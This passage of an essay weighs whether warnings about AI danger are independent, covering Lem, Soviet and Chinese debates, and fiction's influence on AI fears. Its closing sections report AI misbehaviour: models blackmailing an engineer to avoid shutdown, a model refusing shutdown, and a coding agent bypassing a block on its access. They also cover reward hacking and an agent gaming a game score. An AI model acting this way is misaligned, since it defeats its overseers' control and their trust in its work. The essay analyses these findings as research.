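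Lem started from a proposal by Stafford Beer, a pioneer of cybernetics in industry, for a steel mill whose electronic "brain" would keep it in equilibrium, as an organism keeps itself alive. Organisms survive at the expense of other organisms, so Lem asked whether the mill would have the right to devour its competitors. Beer put a board of owners above the brain to settle such questions. Lem thought this only seemed to help, because the brain's routine decisions about pay and dismissals already affect people's lives. A mill that did its job too well might bankrupt all its rivals and bring down the national economy.

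An obvious remedy is a larger machine to supervise the smaller ones and make them respect labour law and fair competition. Lem imagined how this supervisor, which he called the Black Box, might work:

1. Its task is to keep a whole economy in equilibrium, and a high standard of living is part of that equilibrium.
2. It is so complex that nobody, including its designer, knows how it reaches its decisions. It learns from its mistakes and acts on statistical correlations without knowing what causes them.
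3. Population growth threatens the standard of living, so the machine looks for anything that goes with fewer births.
4. It notices that births fall as more people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, and it promotes the medicine.

The medicine causes a mutation that reduces fertility only in combination with a second mutation, caused by a popular baldness remedy. The machine reports the correlation to its human advisers, as its rules require. They test the medicine on animals and find nothing wrong, because the animals haven't been given the baldness remedy. The population loses some of its fertility, though nobody has lied, disobeyed or chosen this outcome.

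Lem also gave the advisers a "safety brake". In a simpler version of the story, the machine proposes putting a contraceptive chemical in the drinking water, and the advisers stop it. Most cases would be less obvious, though, and if the advisers used the brake too often, the machine could no longer regulate anything. After being stopped two or three times, the machine would also probably reach the same result another way, such as by rewarding small families financially or encouraging people to marry late. Lem insisted that it was only a device searching for whatever restores equilibrium, not an "electronic Satan", and that it would not resent the brake.

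Lem's story is in one respect a better example than Wiener's war game, where the programmers wrote the wrong rules for winning and wiser ones might have done better. Lem's overseers know the machine's goal, hear about its plans and can stop it, but they still can't tell that they should. The story extends Wiener's point about the off switch even to people who are watching closely.

Lem admitted that the example is contrived, though he thought the recent case of thalidomide, a medicine that caused birth defects, made it less improbable. It is also only partly about AI danger. The people in it survive but lose the power to decide their own future. Lem offered the story as a reason never to put such a machine in charge, and a government that took his advice would be safe from it, as with Wiener's war machine.

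Lem rejected the other familiar version of the warning, that thinking machines would revolt. He called this an old satanic myth that credits machines with human motives, and wrote that if a machine ever developed a personality, it would be nothing like ours. He expected dangers that nobody could yet imagine. So he can't be cited in support of every warning on the usual lists.

Lem took from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby the idea of an intelligence amplifier, which might have an IQ of 10,000. He considered the objection that nobody can program a machine cleverer than themselves, and answered that engineers might build one without understanding how it worked, much as a person can jump a ditch without knowing the mechanics of jumping. But he also had doubts about runaway growth, because he expected science to run out of scientists. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled every ten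 years and the number of discoveries only every thirty, so each doubling of discoveries took eight times as many scientists.

Lem thought an army of artificial scientists would delay this crisis but could not overcome it, since nobody can increase their number without limit. His figures bear on the premise that Good left out in 1965, that the improvements keep coming. If the same relation held for machines, the process would keep up its pace only if each doubling of discoveries made possible eight times as much research. Lem allowed that ever greater amplifiers, or some quite different way of getting information from nature, might break through the barrier. But he published a reason to doubt the intelligence explosion before Good's best-known statement of it appeared.

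Lem therefore took the general worry from Wiener, or at least knew that Wiener shared it, and added his own argument. He also meets the test for a useful follower fairly well, because he rejected much of what he found in the same literature. The later English-language writers probably took nothing from *Summa*, since no complete English translation existed until 2013.

### The Soviet dispute over thinking machines

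On 6 April 1961 Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the great mathematicians of the century, gave a lecture called "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University. It attracted a lot of sympathy and some fierce opposition. *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968) printed an account of it with a reply.

Kolmogorov believed we should define thinking by what a system can do. If we could discuss the problems of modern science intelligently with a material system, we would have to accept that it was thinking. Since he saw no limit in principle to what a large enough system of simple parts could do, he concluded that artificial thinking beings were possible, with emotions and a will, and able to reproduce and evolve into higher forms.

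He also knew some of the same sources as the people who gave warnings. He cited Turing's "Can a Machine Think?", evidently the Russian edition of the 1950 paper, and recommended "Friend", Lem's story about a machine that wants to control humanity. He drew no warning from either. He mentioned Lem's story because he was interested in minds that might not resemble ours, and he went on to ask whether a highly organised being could look like mould spread over a rock.

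Near the end, Kolmogorov called it "silly and senseless" to fear our "simulation by automatons". Many people, he said, found it degrading that a human being might be a finite system that others could describe completely and copy. He wanted them to take satisfaction in our ability to create such wonderful things. Turing was responding to the same fear when he wrote about people with their heads in the sand. Neither remark settles whether the machines would stay under control, so it would be misleading to quote Kolmogorov's as a reply to people who worry about AI.

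Ernst Kol'man, a member of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, gave the orthodox Marxist reply. He argued that machines are products of human labour, whereas people are products of natural evolution. A machine that writes its own program or forms a hypothesis does so only because its designers programmed it to. He concluded that machines will always be derivative of people and carry out auxiliary operations for purposes people have set. Kol'man took this last description from an encyclopaedia article by Kolmogorov himself.

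The editors agreed with him in their foreword. They thought machines would still be carrying out a human design even in the "almost fantastic case" where the machines reproduced themselves or built improved versions. So the editors considered something like the first step of an intelligence explosion and saw no danger in it.

Wiener had already answered this argument with Samuel's checkers program, which showed that a designer can be the source of everything a machine does without knowing what it will do. If Kol'man's argument is sound, it counts against the possibility of a machine that forms its own wishes, but not against Lem's Black Box, whose only purpose is the one people gave it.

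The 1968 collection also contains Lem's "Myths of Science", presumably the chapter of *Summa* in which he denies that machines will revolt. If so, the editors had found an ally in Lem against the fear of machines, although a few pages later in *Summa* he gives one of the better arguments for that fear.

Viktor Glushkov, another leading Soviet cybernetician, is no better an example of independent concern about AI. He spent much of his career trying to build a national computer network to manage the planned economy, a system close to the machine Lem hoped nobody would install.

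A count of foreign warnings should also include people who thought about the same machines and gave no warning. With the invented figures used earlier, each such silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.78. If Lem's warning has a ratio of 1.5, because he partly followed Wiener, then combining it with the silence of Kolmogorov and Kol'man gives a ratio of about 0.91. On those figures, the Eastern European evidence would slightly lower the probability of danger.

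I would not put much weight on that result. Kolmogorov asked whether thinking machines were possible and hardly considered whether they would be safe, so his silence should count for less than it does in the calculation. Debunking arguments also apply to reassuring beliefs as much as to alarming ones. Kol'man, for example, would probably have denied that machines could escape human purposes whatever the truth, because his philosophy required it, so the ratio for him is close to 1.

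### Strong AI in China

Chinese writers discussing the danger usually use the term "strong AI", which roughly means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. Western warnings had reached them before most of this discussion began. By about 2016, Chinese engineers were quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that AI "could spell the end of the human race".

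In early 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a well-known machine learning researcher, published a two-page piece on strong AI in the newsletter of the China Computer Federation. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites it for the view that mainstream academics don't regard AGI as a direction for development and that researchers should not actively pursue it, because of various concerns. In the next issue Huang Tiejun took the opposite position, arguing that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence.

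Three years later Huang was one of the seven authors of the paper by Liu and colleagues, which appeared in Chinese in an engineering journal. It is the clearest early Chinese statement of AI danger among the texts considered here, and its central argument is familiar:

1. People can control the first version of a system that develops itself.
2. The system could then design the rules for its own further development, possibly much more efficiently than people could.
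3. By improving itself repeatedly, it would go far beyond human understanding.
4. Once it surpasses people in every ability and becomes conscious, nobody can be sure that it will go on obeying them.

Steps (2) and (3) come from Good, and most of the rest comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The paper uses his term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a powerful system stops obeying. It goes through his four ways of choosing a machine's motives: direct specification, domesticity, augmentation and indirect normativity. It even repeats his example of a machine that has to make people smile and does it by stimulating their facial muscles.

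The paper openly states that China is behind the international frontier on AGI safety, and that Chinese academics and companies pay more attention to developing AI than to making it secure. It concludes, in English translation, that the default result of an intelligence explosion "will inevitably be catastrophic". Bostrom had titled his chapter on the subject with a question, "Is the default outcome doom?" I think someone who had tested his argument hard would have been more careful than he was, not less.

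Consciousness in step (4) is an addition that weakens the argument, because Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't need to be conscious to turn the planet into a factory. Some of the engineering proposals look more original. One is to add handwritten rules to the part of the system that chooses actions, because the part that learns values is too complicated to constrain. Another is to monitor the machine's behaviour with trusted computing, a defence against malicious code, and interrupt the machine when it departs from the values people intended.

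The paper also illustrates how Chinese warnings reach English readers. The translation includes thanks to Brian Tse for his contribution. Tse founded Concordia Consulting and was a policy affiliate of GovAI, which began in Bostrom's institute. A translator with those interests will naturally choose papers about them, so English readers could find a Chinese warning whether three or thirty in a hundred Chinese papers on strong AI contained one.

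More recent authors are not isolated from the English-language field either. Weibing Wang, an independent researcher in China, argued in an English preprint of December 2024 that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In his account, a catastrophe requires a system that has harmful goals, conceals its intentions and has great power. Preventing any one of these conditions should prevent the catastrophe, and Wang proposes doing so through AI alignment, monitoring and what he calls power security. "Alignment" is the English-language field's term for making an AI system's goals match human ones.

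Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, compares four scientific responses to the danger. The English abstract credits the first, "scientist AI", to "Joshua". This must be Yoshua Bengio, who proposed a system of that name, and whose first name seems to have changed in translation into Chinese and back. Yang adds that critics often find the idea too idealistic, so he does more than repeat Bengio, but he is plainly taking part in a discussion that Bengio started.

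The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance also surveyed Chinese researchers on whether anyone should build strong AI at all. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023) is based on 1,032 valid questionnaires, mainly from young and middle-aged students and scholars who work on AI. The centre's director, Zeng Yi, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside Hinton and Bengio.

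The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together in person since October 2023. Participants include Russell, Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The meetings may be very useful for diplomacy, but the participants draft their statements together, so the statements provide almost no evidence that Chinese and Western scientists reached the same view separately.

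### Chinese scholars who disagree

Bin Liu, who works at Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in eastern China, posted his objection in English in March 2021, in *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"*. Liu treats weak and strong AI as separate research paradigms, so he does not count success at image classification or the board game Go as progress towards strong AI. If he is right, there is no reason to expect the machines that the warnings describe. But whether his objection holds depends on what later systems turn out to do, and he made it well before ChatGPT appeared.

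The philosophy paper *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* (roughly, "From a Society with One Kind of Intelligent Being to a Society with Several") makes the stronger claim that AGI is unattainable in principle because the problem of how to distinguish humans from machines is insurmountable. Even if this were true, a system could be dangerous without meeting a philosopher's definition of general intelligence. The machines Wiener and Lem describe do damage without being like people in any deep sense.

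The paper refers to Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 and cites OpenAI's charter. So this disagreement, like the warnings, takes its subject from American forecasts.

Some Chinese philosophers question the values behind warnings about AI. They accept that robots might one day escape control, but argue that human supremacy is not self-evident and that people would have to treat such robots as other persons. Someone with this view could still think that what others call AI danger is quite likely, and object only to the word "danger".

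### A warning from the Vatican

Religious bodies had thought about human nature long before computers, but their warnings about AI may not be independent of those from AI researchers. The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova*, of January 2025, mentions the possibility that AI could threaten the survival of humanity and asks for serious attention to it, but presents this as a concern that some AI researchers have expressed. The concern appears in a discussion of weapons, on the reasoning that a machine able to kill precisely on its own is only a small step from one capable of large-scale destruction.

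In the note, the Vatican's theologians deny that AI has intelligence in the human sense, as Kol'man did. He found this reassuring, but they evidently do not. On this point they are closer to Wiener, who worried about machines that were merely fast and literal.

### Which cases are separate

None of these warnings is clearly independent of the English-language ones. Liu and colleagues, Wang, Yang and the Vatican all derive theirs from English-language work, and the International Dialogues include some of the people who gave the English-language warnings. Lem's general idea should be counted as derived too, because he had read Wiener. But his account of overseers who can't tell when to use the brake seems to be his own, and it is the most independent reasoning in the group.

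It is harder to tell whether Zhou reached his view independently. By 2018 he had almost certainly heard Hawking's warning, but he may have had his own reasons for advising researchers to leave strong AI alone. The same is true of the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who published an article in Chinese that year on AI's near and distant worries and treated them partly as questions of ontology, the study of what kinds of things exist. In the 1968 collection, the editors mention scholars who had begun to discuss machines displacing people. One of them could have given a warning without Wiener's influence.

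The usual lists of early warnings about AI include none from Japan, India or Africa. This is poor evidence that nobody there gave one, because the lists' compilers worked mostly from English sources. Recent researchers in these places have easy access to Bostrom's work, so only an old text would be much evidence of independent convergence.

Even the Soviet material is available in English largely by accident. The US Army had the 1968 collection translated during the Cold War, and its version omits some of the articles. *Soviet scientific programme on AI* points out that historians have yet to reconstruct what the Soviet schools of thought about algorithms had in common. The most valuable discovery would be a Russian or Polish text from before the late 1950s that explains how a machine could escape its makers' control and does not mention Wiener. Agapov's article shows that Soviet journalists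 were already reading American magazines about thinking machines in 1950, so there was only a short period in which someone could have written such a text independently.

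## Whether shared stories spoil the agreement

A Soviet engineer who had never heard of Wiener could still have seen *Revolt of the Machines*, Aleksei Tolstoy's 1924 adaptation of Čapek's play about robots. If everyone who warned about AI knew a story like this, the stories could have frightened them all, and it may hardly matter whether they had read one another.

### The charge that the warnings come from fiction

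The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that Turing and Good, the first people in the AI field to imagine machines taking over, got the idea from fiction, not science. She thinks the transhumanists of the 1990s made the same mistake of reading stories literally. She argues that a novel is open to many interpretations, and that people who treat it as a forecast turn it into a myth that serves whoever is in power.

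Her charge is strongest in this form:

1. People told stories about creations that turn on their makers long before anyone could build a thinking machine.
2. They told them because the stories are exciting or make a point about human beings, so the stories would exist whether or not AI is dangerous.
3. The people who later warned about AI knew these stories, and several cited them.
4. The stories persuaded them, and evidence did not.
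5. So they would probably have given the same warnings if AI were harmless, and their agreement is poor evidence that it isn't.

Steps (1) to (3) are mostly true, so the charge depends on (4). Citations can't establish (4), because people also cite stories to illustrate what they already think. Heffernan's better evidence is that writers on AI often offer fiction where a scientist would offer proof. That fairly describes Turing's one sentence about machines taking control, but not Wiener's war game or Omohundro's drives, which are arguments a reader can follow without knowing any story.

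Heffernan also suggests that sincere believers find the stories so persuasive today because they can't face the environmental and social damage the AI industry does, and unconsciously fear rogue machines instead. This may be true of some people, but it assumes from the start that the fear is irrational. It can also apply only to recent believers, since Turing wrote before there was an AI industry.

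Scientists have influenced fiction too. Stanley Kubrick consulted computer scientists, including Good, when he made *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Heffernan argues that the film's computer, HAL, later shaped research. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) also describes influence in both directions, and mentions college courses that use science fiction to teach AI. A researcher who learned to worry about AI from HAL may therefore have got some of that worry indirectly from Good.

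*AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (West Coast Stat Views, 2026) makes a cruder version of the charge. It cites an Arthur C. Clarke story from January 1965 as an early example of the idea that a complex enough system will suddenly wake up with a survival instinct and a wish to dominate. Good had written about extermination by machines in 1959, so his idea didn't come from Clarke's story. Omohundro derives self-preservation from having a goal, rather than assuming that an instinct appears by itself.

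### What the stories contain

Things go wrong in the old tales for quite different reasons, though people tend to mention them together as if they all had the same moral.

In the version of the golem legend that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, a man makes a servant out of clay and writes a word on its forehead. He can stop the servant by rubbing out a letter, but it grows every day until he can no longer reach its forehead. He orders it to take off his boots, and when it bends down he erases the letter, and the clay falls on him and kills him. He dies because he waited until the means of stopping the golem was out of reach, not because it wished to rebel.

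Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), whose plot goes back to the Greek satirist Lucian, is about a command with no stopping point. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and forgets the word that ends the spell. He chops the broom in two, and both halves keep fetching water.

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) has neither problem. Victor Frankenstein's creature is gentle at first and becomes murderous after everyone, beginning with Victor, rejects him. The passage closest to AI danger comes later, when Victor destroys the companion he is making for the creature because he fears the couple's descendants might threaten the whole human race.

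In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a company manufactures robots from living material as cheap labour. Taylor and Dorin write in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that a scientist at the factory gives some of the robots more human feelings, such as pain and irritability, and that they come to despise their masters. The besieged humans have only the secret formula left to bargain with, and the robots can't make more of themselves without it. Heffernan reads the play as an attack on a system that treats people as production costs, and this is surely a large part of its meaning.

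None of these stories has a machine that improves itself, but pulp magazines had published that idea decades before Good did. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), the people of a distant planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make better versions of itself. This story is the best evidence in the literature for a fictional source of the intelligence explosion. But Campbell's machine is benevolent, and it leaves the planet when it sees that its care is making the people helpless. Someone who took the idea of repeated self-improvement from this story would have had to get the idea that such a machine is dangerous from somewhere else.

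### Butler's argument and Butler's joke

Butler is the most important case because his text contains an argument as well as a plot. In his 1863 letter, which Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints in full, he applied Darwin's theory to machines. He wrote that watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals.

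He expected people to become the machines' servants and thought this might be quite pleasant. He reasoned that the machines would treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs, because they would need us to repair them and build new ones. He then demanded that people destroy every machine immediately, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun.

Butler changed his mind repeatedly. In a letter of 1865, he described machines as extensions of the human body that make us stronger. By 1872, in *Erewhon*, he had a darker theory that machines live on us like parasites because we prefer material comfort to our spiritual interests. The Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

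The mangle suggests that Butler wasn't entirely serious. In the preface to the second edition, he denied that he was mocking Darwin and called the argument a "specious misuse of analogy". He hinted that his real target was another book, which he refused to name. Heffernan, who considers Turing very literal-minded, concludes that he took seriously an argument Butler had designed to be bad. But Taylor and Dorin describe Butler as wrestling with the idea throughout his career. The two readings are compatible, since an author can make fun of an idea that bothers him.

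In any case, Butler's intentions can't make the argument better or worse. Without the jokes, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Each owner gains from having better machines, including machines that build other machines.
2. So people will keep improving machines, whether or not anyone wants the final result.
3. People will come to depend on the machines and be unable to give them up.
4. For now the machines depend on people too. Once they can maintain and reproduce themselves, they will no longer have that reason to treat us well.

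Steps (1) to (3) don't need the analogy with Darwin and could be true of any profitable technology. Step (4) is weaker, because it assumes machines have interests. Butler's own theory also gives a reason to doubt step (4). If machines survive by being useful to people, the survivors should be the useful ones, and people have bred dogs on that principle for thousands of years without losing control of them.

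Other Victorians had similar ideas around the same time. In about 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, gave a paper to a Cambridge debating society about a machine with a brain of wheels and belts. It would learn from experience and might make others like itself, and Taylor and Dorin quote him as saying that natural selection would then be "in full operation". He seems to have drawn no alarming conclusion. In 1879 George Eliot had a character discuss machines that reproduce, evolve and leave people to degenerate. Asked where he got these ideas, he replies that they seem to be flying around in the air with other germs. Butler suspected that Eliot had copied him.

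Darwin's theory and the new factories therefore suggested evolving machines to several people within twenty years. Marshall's indifference shows that someone could have the idea without fearing it.

### Topics, arguments and feelings

A reader can take at least three things from a story: a topic to think about, an argument to check, or a feeling that replaces checking. Of these, only the feeling clearly makes the reader's conclusion less independent.

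The harmlessness of a shared topic is easy to show with the earlier invented probabilities of a warning, 0.30 if the danger is real and 0.10 if it isn't. Suppose nobody considers the question at all unless a story brings it to mind, and that stories do this for a fraction *c* of thinkers. The likelihood ratio of a warning is then

(c × 0.30) / (c × 0.10) = 3

whatever the value of *c*. Even if a single bestseller sets all five thinkers to work, the ratio for five warnings is still c × 0.30⁵ divided by c × 0.10⁵, or 243. Without the story there would have been fewer warnings, but each would have been worth the same.

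This assumes that the story affects only whether people think about machines, not what they conclude. A story can also narrow which dangers they consider. Someone who first meets intelligent machines in a tale of revolt may spend years thinking about revolt and miss duller dangers, such as Lem's medicine against tooth decay.

Readers who take an argument from a story are like people who inherited their argument from Good. They may all overlook the same flaw, but other people can look for it. Grba, for example, objects to Bostrom that software with a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. The objection fails because Bostrom treats power as a means to whatever goal the software has. It is still the right sort of criticism, because whether it succeeds doesn't depend on which stories Bostrom read.

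A feeling is different because it makes people warn whether or not the danger is real, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

It is hard to tell from outside which of these a person took from a story, and many people must have taken all three. One sign of checking is that someone reaches a conclusion the story doesn't contain. Wiener kept the moral of "The Monkey's Paw" but added the problem of training a machine for a war that nobody can rehearse. Yudkowsky's instant conversion on reading Vinge looks much more like a feeling, though he later did a lot of checking.

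### Darwin, Wallace and Malthus

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, also had a shared source in Thomas Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. Darwin read it in 1838. Wallace read it in the 1840s and remembered it in 1858, while ill with a fever in the Malay Archipelago. Malthus argued that populations tend to grow faster than their food supply, so many individuals must die, and Darwin and Wallace each asked which ones would survive.

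In a 1961 paper, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that several people independently making the same discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person are the exception needing explanation. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest three or more. By his count, people had reached this theory of discovery itself on 18 separate occasions between 1828 and 1922. Merton thought that once a culture has accumulated the necessary knowledge and enough people are looking at a problem, somebody will almost inevitably solve it. On this account, a shared background makes independent discovery possible, so having read the same book shouldn't automatically disqualify people's agreement from counting as independent.

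Malthus gave Darwin and Wallace an argument about population, but not their conclusion. He thought breeding had firm limits, and that no breeder would ever produce a sheep with a head as small as a rat's. Darwin tested the argument against his South American specimens and the work of pigeon breeders, and Wallace tested it against what he had seen in the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago. They could still both have been wrong if Malthus had been wrong about population, but people could check his claim by counting.

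The comparison gives the argument from convergence only limited support. Darwin and Wallace had thousands of specimens between them, while Turing, Wiener and Good had a few primitive computers and no intelligent machines. We also remember Darwin and Wallace because they were right. After Giovanni Schiaparelli reported channels on Mars in 1877, several experienced astronomers drew networks of straight canals that don't exist. Those astronomers had heard what they were supposed to see. In 1903, however, the astronomer Walter Maunder published an experiment in which schoolboys copied a picture of a planet from across a room. The picture had spots and smudges but no canals, and some of the boys drew straight lines.

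### A common cause that needs no text

The boys' eyes had joined up the smudges, and separating the observers could not have prevented this. People may have a similar tendency to see minds and rivals in things. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Only one person described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others generally described living beings, and many saw a bully, a fight and a chase.

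If this tendency also makes people fear machines, the argument from convergence has the same weakness as an ancient argument that infers the gods' existence from the belief of all peoples in them. In Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, the Epicurean speaker claims that nature has planted this belief in every mind. His opponent asks how he can know what all nations think, and suspects that some have no such belief.

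In "Consensus Gentium" (2011), Thomas Kelly takes the argument more seriously than most modern philosophers do. He treats it as an inference to the best explanation. A widespread belief is evidence for its own truth only if its truth helps explain why so many people hold it. If an oversensitive tendency to detect agents explains religious belief just as well, the universality of that belief adds little support for it.

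A general readiness to see rivals explains belief in AI danger less well. Presumably everyone has this instinct, but the belief is far from universal. Turing joked about the prospect, Kolmogorov called a related fear silly, and many experts today are unworried. This explanation also predicts the wrong details. It would lead us to expect machines with grudges and ambitions, like Čapek's robots, and many films have them. But it gives no reason to expect Bostrom's machine that recounts its paperclips, or Lem's regulator, which has no resentment toward anyone.

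But people can start with an instinctive fear and then look for respectable arguments to support it. They would accept weak arguments too easily, and those arguments would look nothing like the original fear. So the details are evidence that the instinct isn't a complete explanation, but they don't show that it had no effect. The same readiness can also make people fond of machines and too willing to trust them, so it isn't clear which way it biases judgments overall.

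### Counting related cultures as separate cases

A universal instinct should leave traces in every culture's stories, but stories from different cultures may share a source. The anthropologist Edward Tylor ran into this problem in 1888, when he presented data on the marriage customs of some 350 peoples to argue that certain customs go together. Francis Galton, who was chairing the meeting, asked how many of the peoples were separate cases, because if some had taken their customs from a common source, Tylor would be counting copies of one original. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. One remedy is to sample only one culture from each group of closely related ones, as George Murdock and Douglas White did in 1969 when they selected 186 societies for comparison.

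The tales about artificial servants would supply far fewer cases if related stories were counted together. Lucian's apprentice and Goethe's are one case, and most of the pulp stories that Taylor and Dorin describe come from a single magazine culture whose writers read one another. An old Chinese story in the *Liezi* is a better candidate for a separate case. A craftsman shows King Mu an artificial man that sings and dances, but when it winks at the king's concubines, the king is furious and ready to execute the craftsman. The craftsman takes it apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue, and the king's anger turns to admiration.

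Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal edited the largest recent comparison, *Imagining AI* (2023), which has chapters on Europe, the Americas, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. They had earlier sorted 300 works into four pairs of hopes and fears, one of which was the hope of dominance and the fear of an uprising. Heffernan complains that this grouping loses the cultural and historical differences between stories and mixes fiction with non-fiction. Much of the 2023 book is about those differences. Its contributors find that people imagine intelligent machines according to their own history and philosophy, even though American films reach nearly everyone. Bing Song, for example, argues that Chinese thinkers have been less alarmed by the idea of superior machines because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought doesn't set humans above everything else. The chapter on Japan is about engineers who want to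 build robots with "heart".

These findings are evidence against a universal dread of created beings. They also complicate the claim that shared stories explain the agreement, because the same story evidently doesn't give everyone the same feeling. A Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, three years after its Prague premiere, and Japan went on to produce Astro Boy, a robot hero whom children love.

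On the other hand, if stories do shape beliefs about AI, we should expect fewer warnings from countries whose stories feature friendly robots. Japan's absence from the usual lists fits this, but it is weak evidence because the compilers relied mostly on English sources. And some Chinese researchers became as alarmed as Bostrom after reading him, whatever their traditional beliefs about human supremacy.

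### Machines trained on the stories

Even evidence from AI systems' own misbehaviour may be contaminated by human fears, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about people and machines that don't want to die. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* explains that a system can predict text accurately only by learning to simulate the characters in it, including science fiction robots. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, when placed in an invented office, sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Those models could have been simulating a fictional character like HAL.

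*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) provided early evidence for this. The researchers told a 52-billion-parameter model that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. They then estimated how strongly individual training passages had influenced the answer. One of the influential passages was a scene from Clarke's sequel to *2001*, in which the crew talks to HAL.

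Alex Turner developed this worry in a 2025 post, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. If he is right, people who write about dangerous AI help to produce it, and its behaviour then seems to confirm their warnings.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a version of this at Anthropic. They generated documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by violating the intent of the task. The documents contained no examples of it. After existing models were trained on them, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent in the largest model and from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent in a smaller one. Documents that described Claude as never cheating lowered the rates to 3.5 and 2.9 per cent. But one of the models showed no increase, and realistic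 later training removed nearly all the worst behaviour.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most writing about AI, roughly 9 per cent of the material. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus generated documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total and showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers gave every model thousands of short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful action, and recorded how often it picked the harmful one. They held some of the scenarios back from the added documents to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents hadn't covered.

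| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What models read about AI clearly affects their answers, but the evidence that stories about rogue AI make them worse is weaker than the headline result. Choosing at random would mean picking the harmful action half the time, and the extra bad examples moved the model only from slightly better than chance to about chance. They had no effect on the held-out scenarios. After further training as a helpful assistant, this model made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Removing writing about AI had a larger effect, but the blocklist removed technical papers and news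 as well as novels, so this result doesn't show that fiction was responsible. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their questions measure which action a model selects, not what it would do.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the blackmail arose because Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or because its safety training had a gap and the model fell back on what it had learned from text. They favour the second explanation, because the safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and the test required the model to act on its own. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of the character Anthropic had trained. Adding documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65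 to 19 per cent.

The researchers call science fiction the most likely source of the model's expectations. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic told the public more flatly that it believed the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil. The experiments don't establish that, because Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but didn't remove bad ones, and a remedy can work without reversing the cause. They got an even better result with examples in which a user had an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice.

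The AI Futures Project, which had itself published a scenario about rogue AI, makes the opposing case in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It thinks that stories matter little compared with later training, in which companies reward models for completing difficult tasks. The paper describes a coding agent at Replit that edited a file against instructions. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get round the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks might do this even if it had never learned from stories about rogue AI. But Kutasov and colleagues' finding suggests that stories can matter where later training has left a gap.

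*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that other researchers explain resistance to shutdown the way Omohundro does: a model that is shut down can't finish its task. The blackmail transcripts fit this explanation, since one model reasoned that it could no longer serve its assigned goal after being decommissioned. But Omohundro's argument is also on the internet, so a model could have learned the reasoning as well as the plot of the stories. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports failures that look less like scenes from a film, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, but those models were also trained on text from the internet.

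Blackmail by a model is evidence of danger even if the model learned it from fiction, because its makers neither wanted the behaviour nor predicted its source. The source matters more for the theory that almost any goal leads to self-preservation. If stories are the cause, the tests give that theory little support, and better training data might solve much of the problem.

There is evidence of goal misspecification that stories could not have influenced. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, rewarding it only for its score. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets. It kept catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The program was not trained on any text. However, it also had no information about its owners, so its behaviour doesn't show whether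 a machine would resist them.

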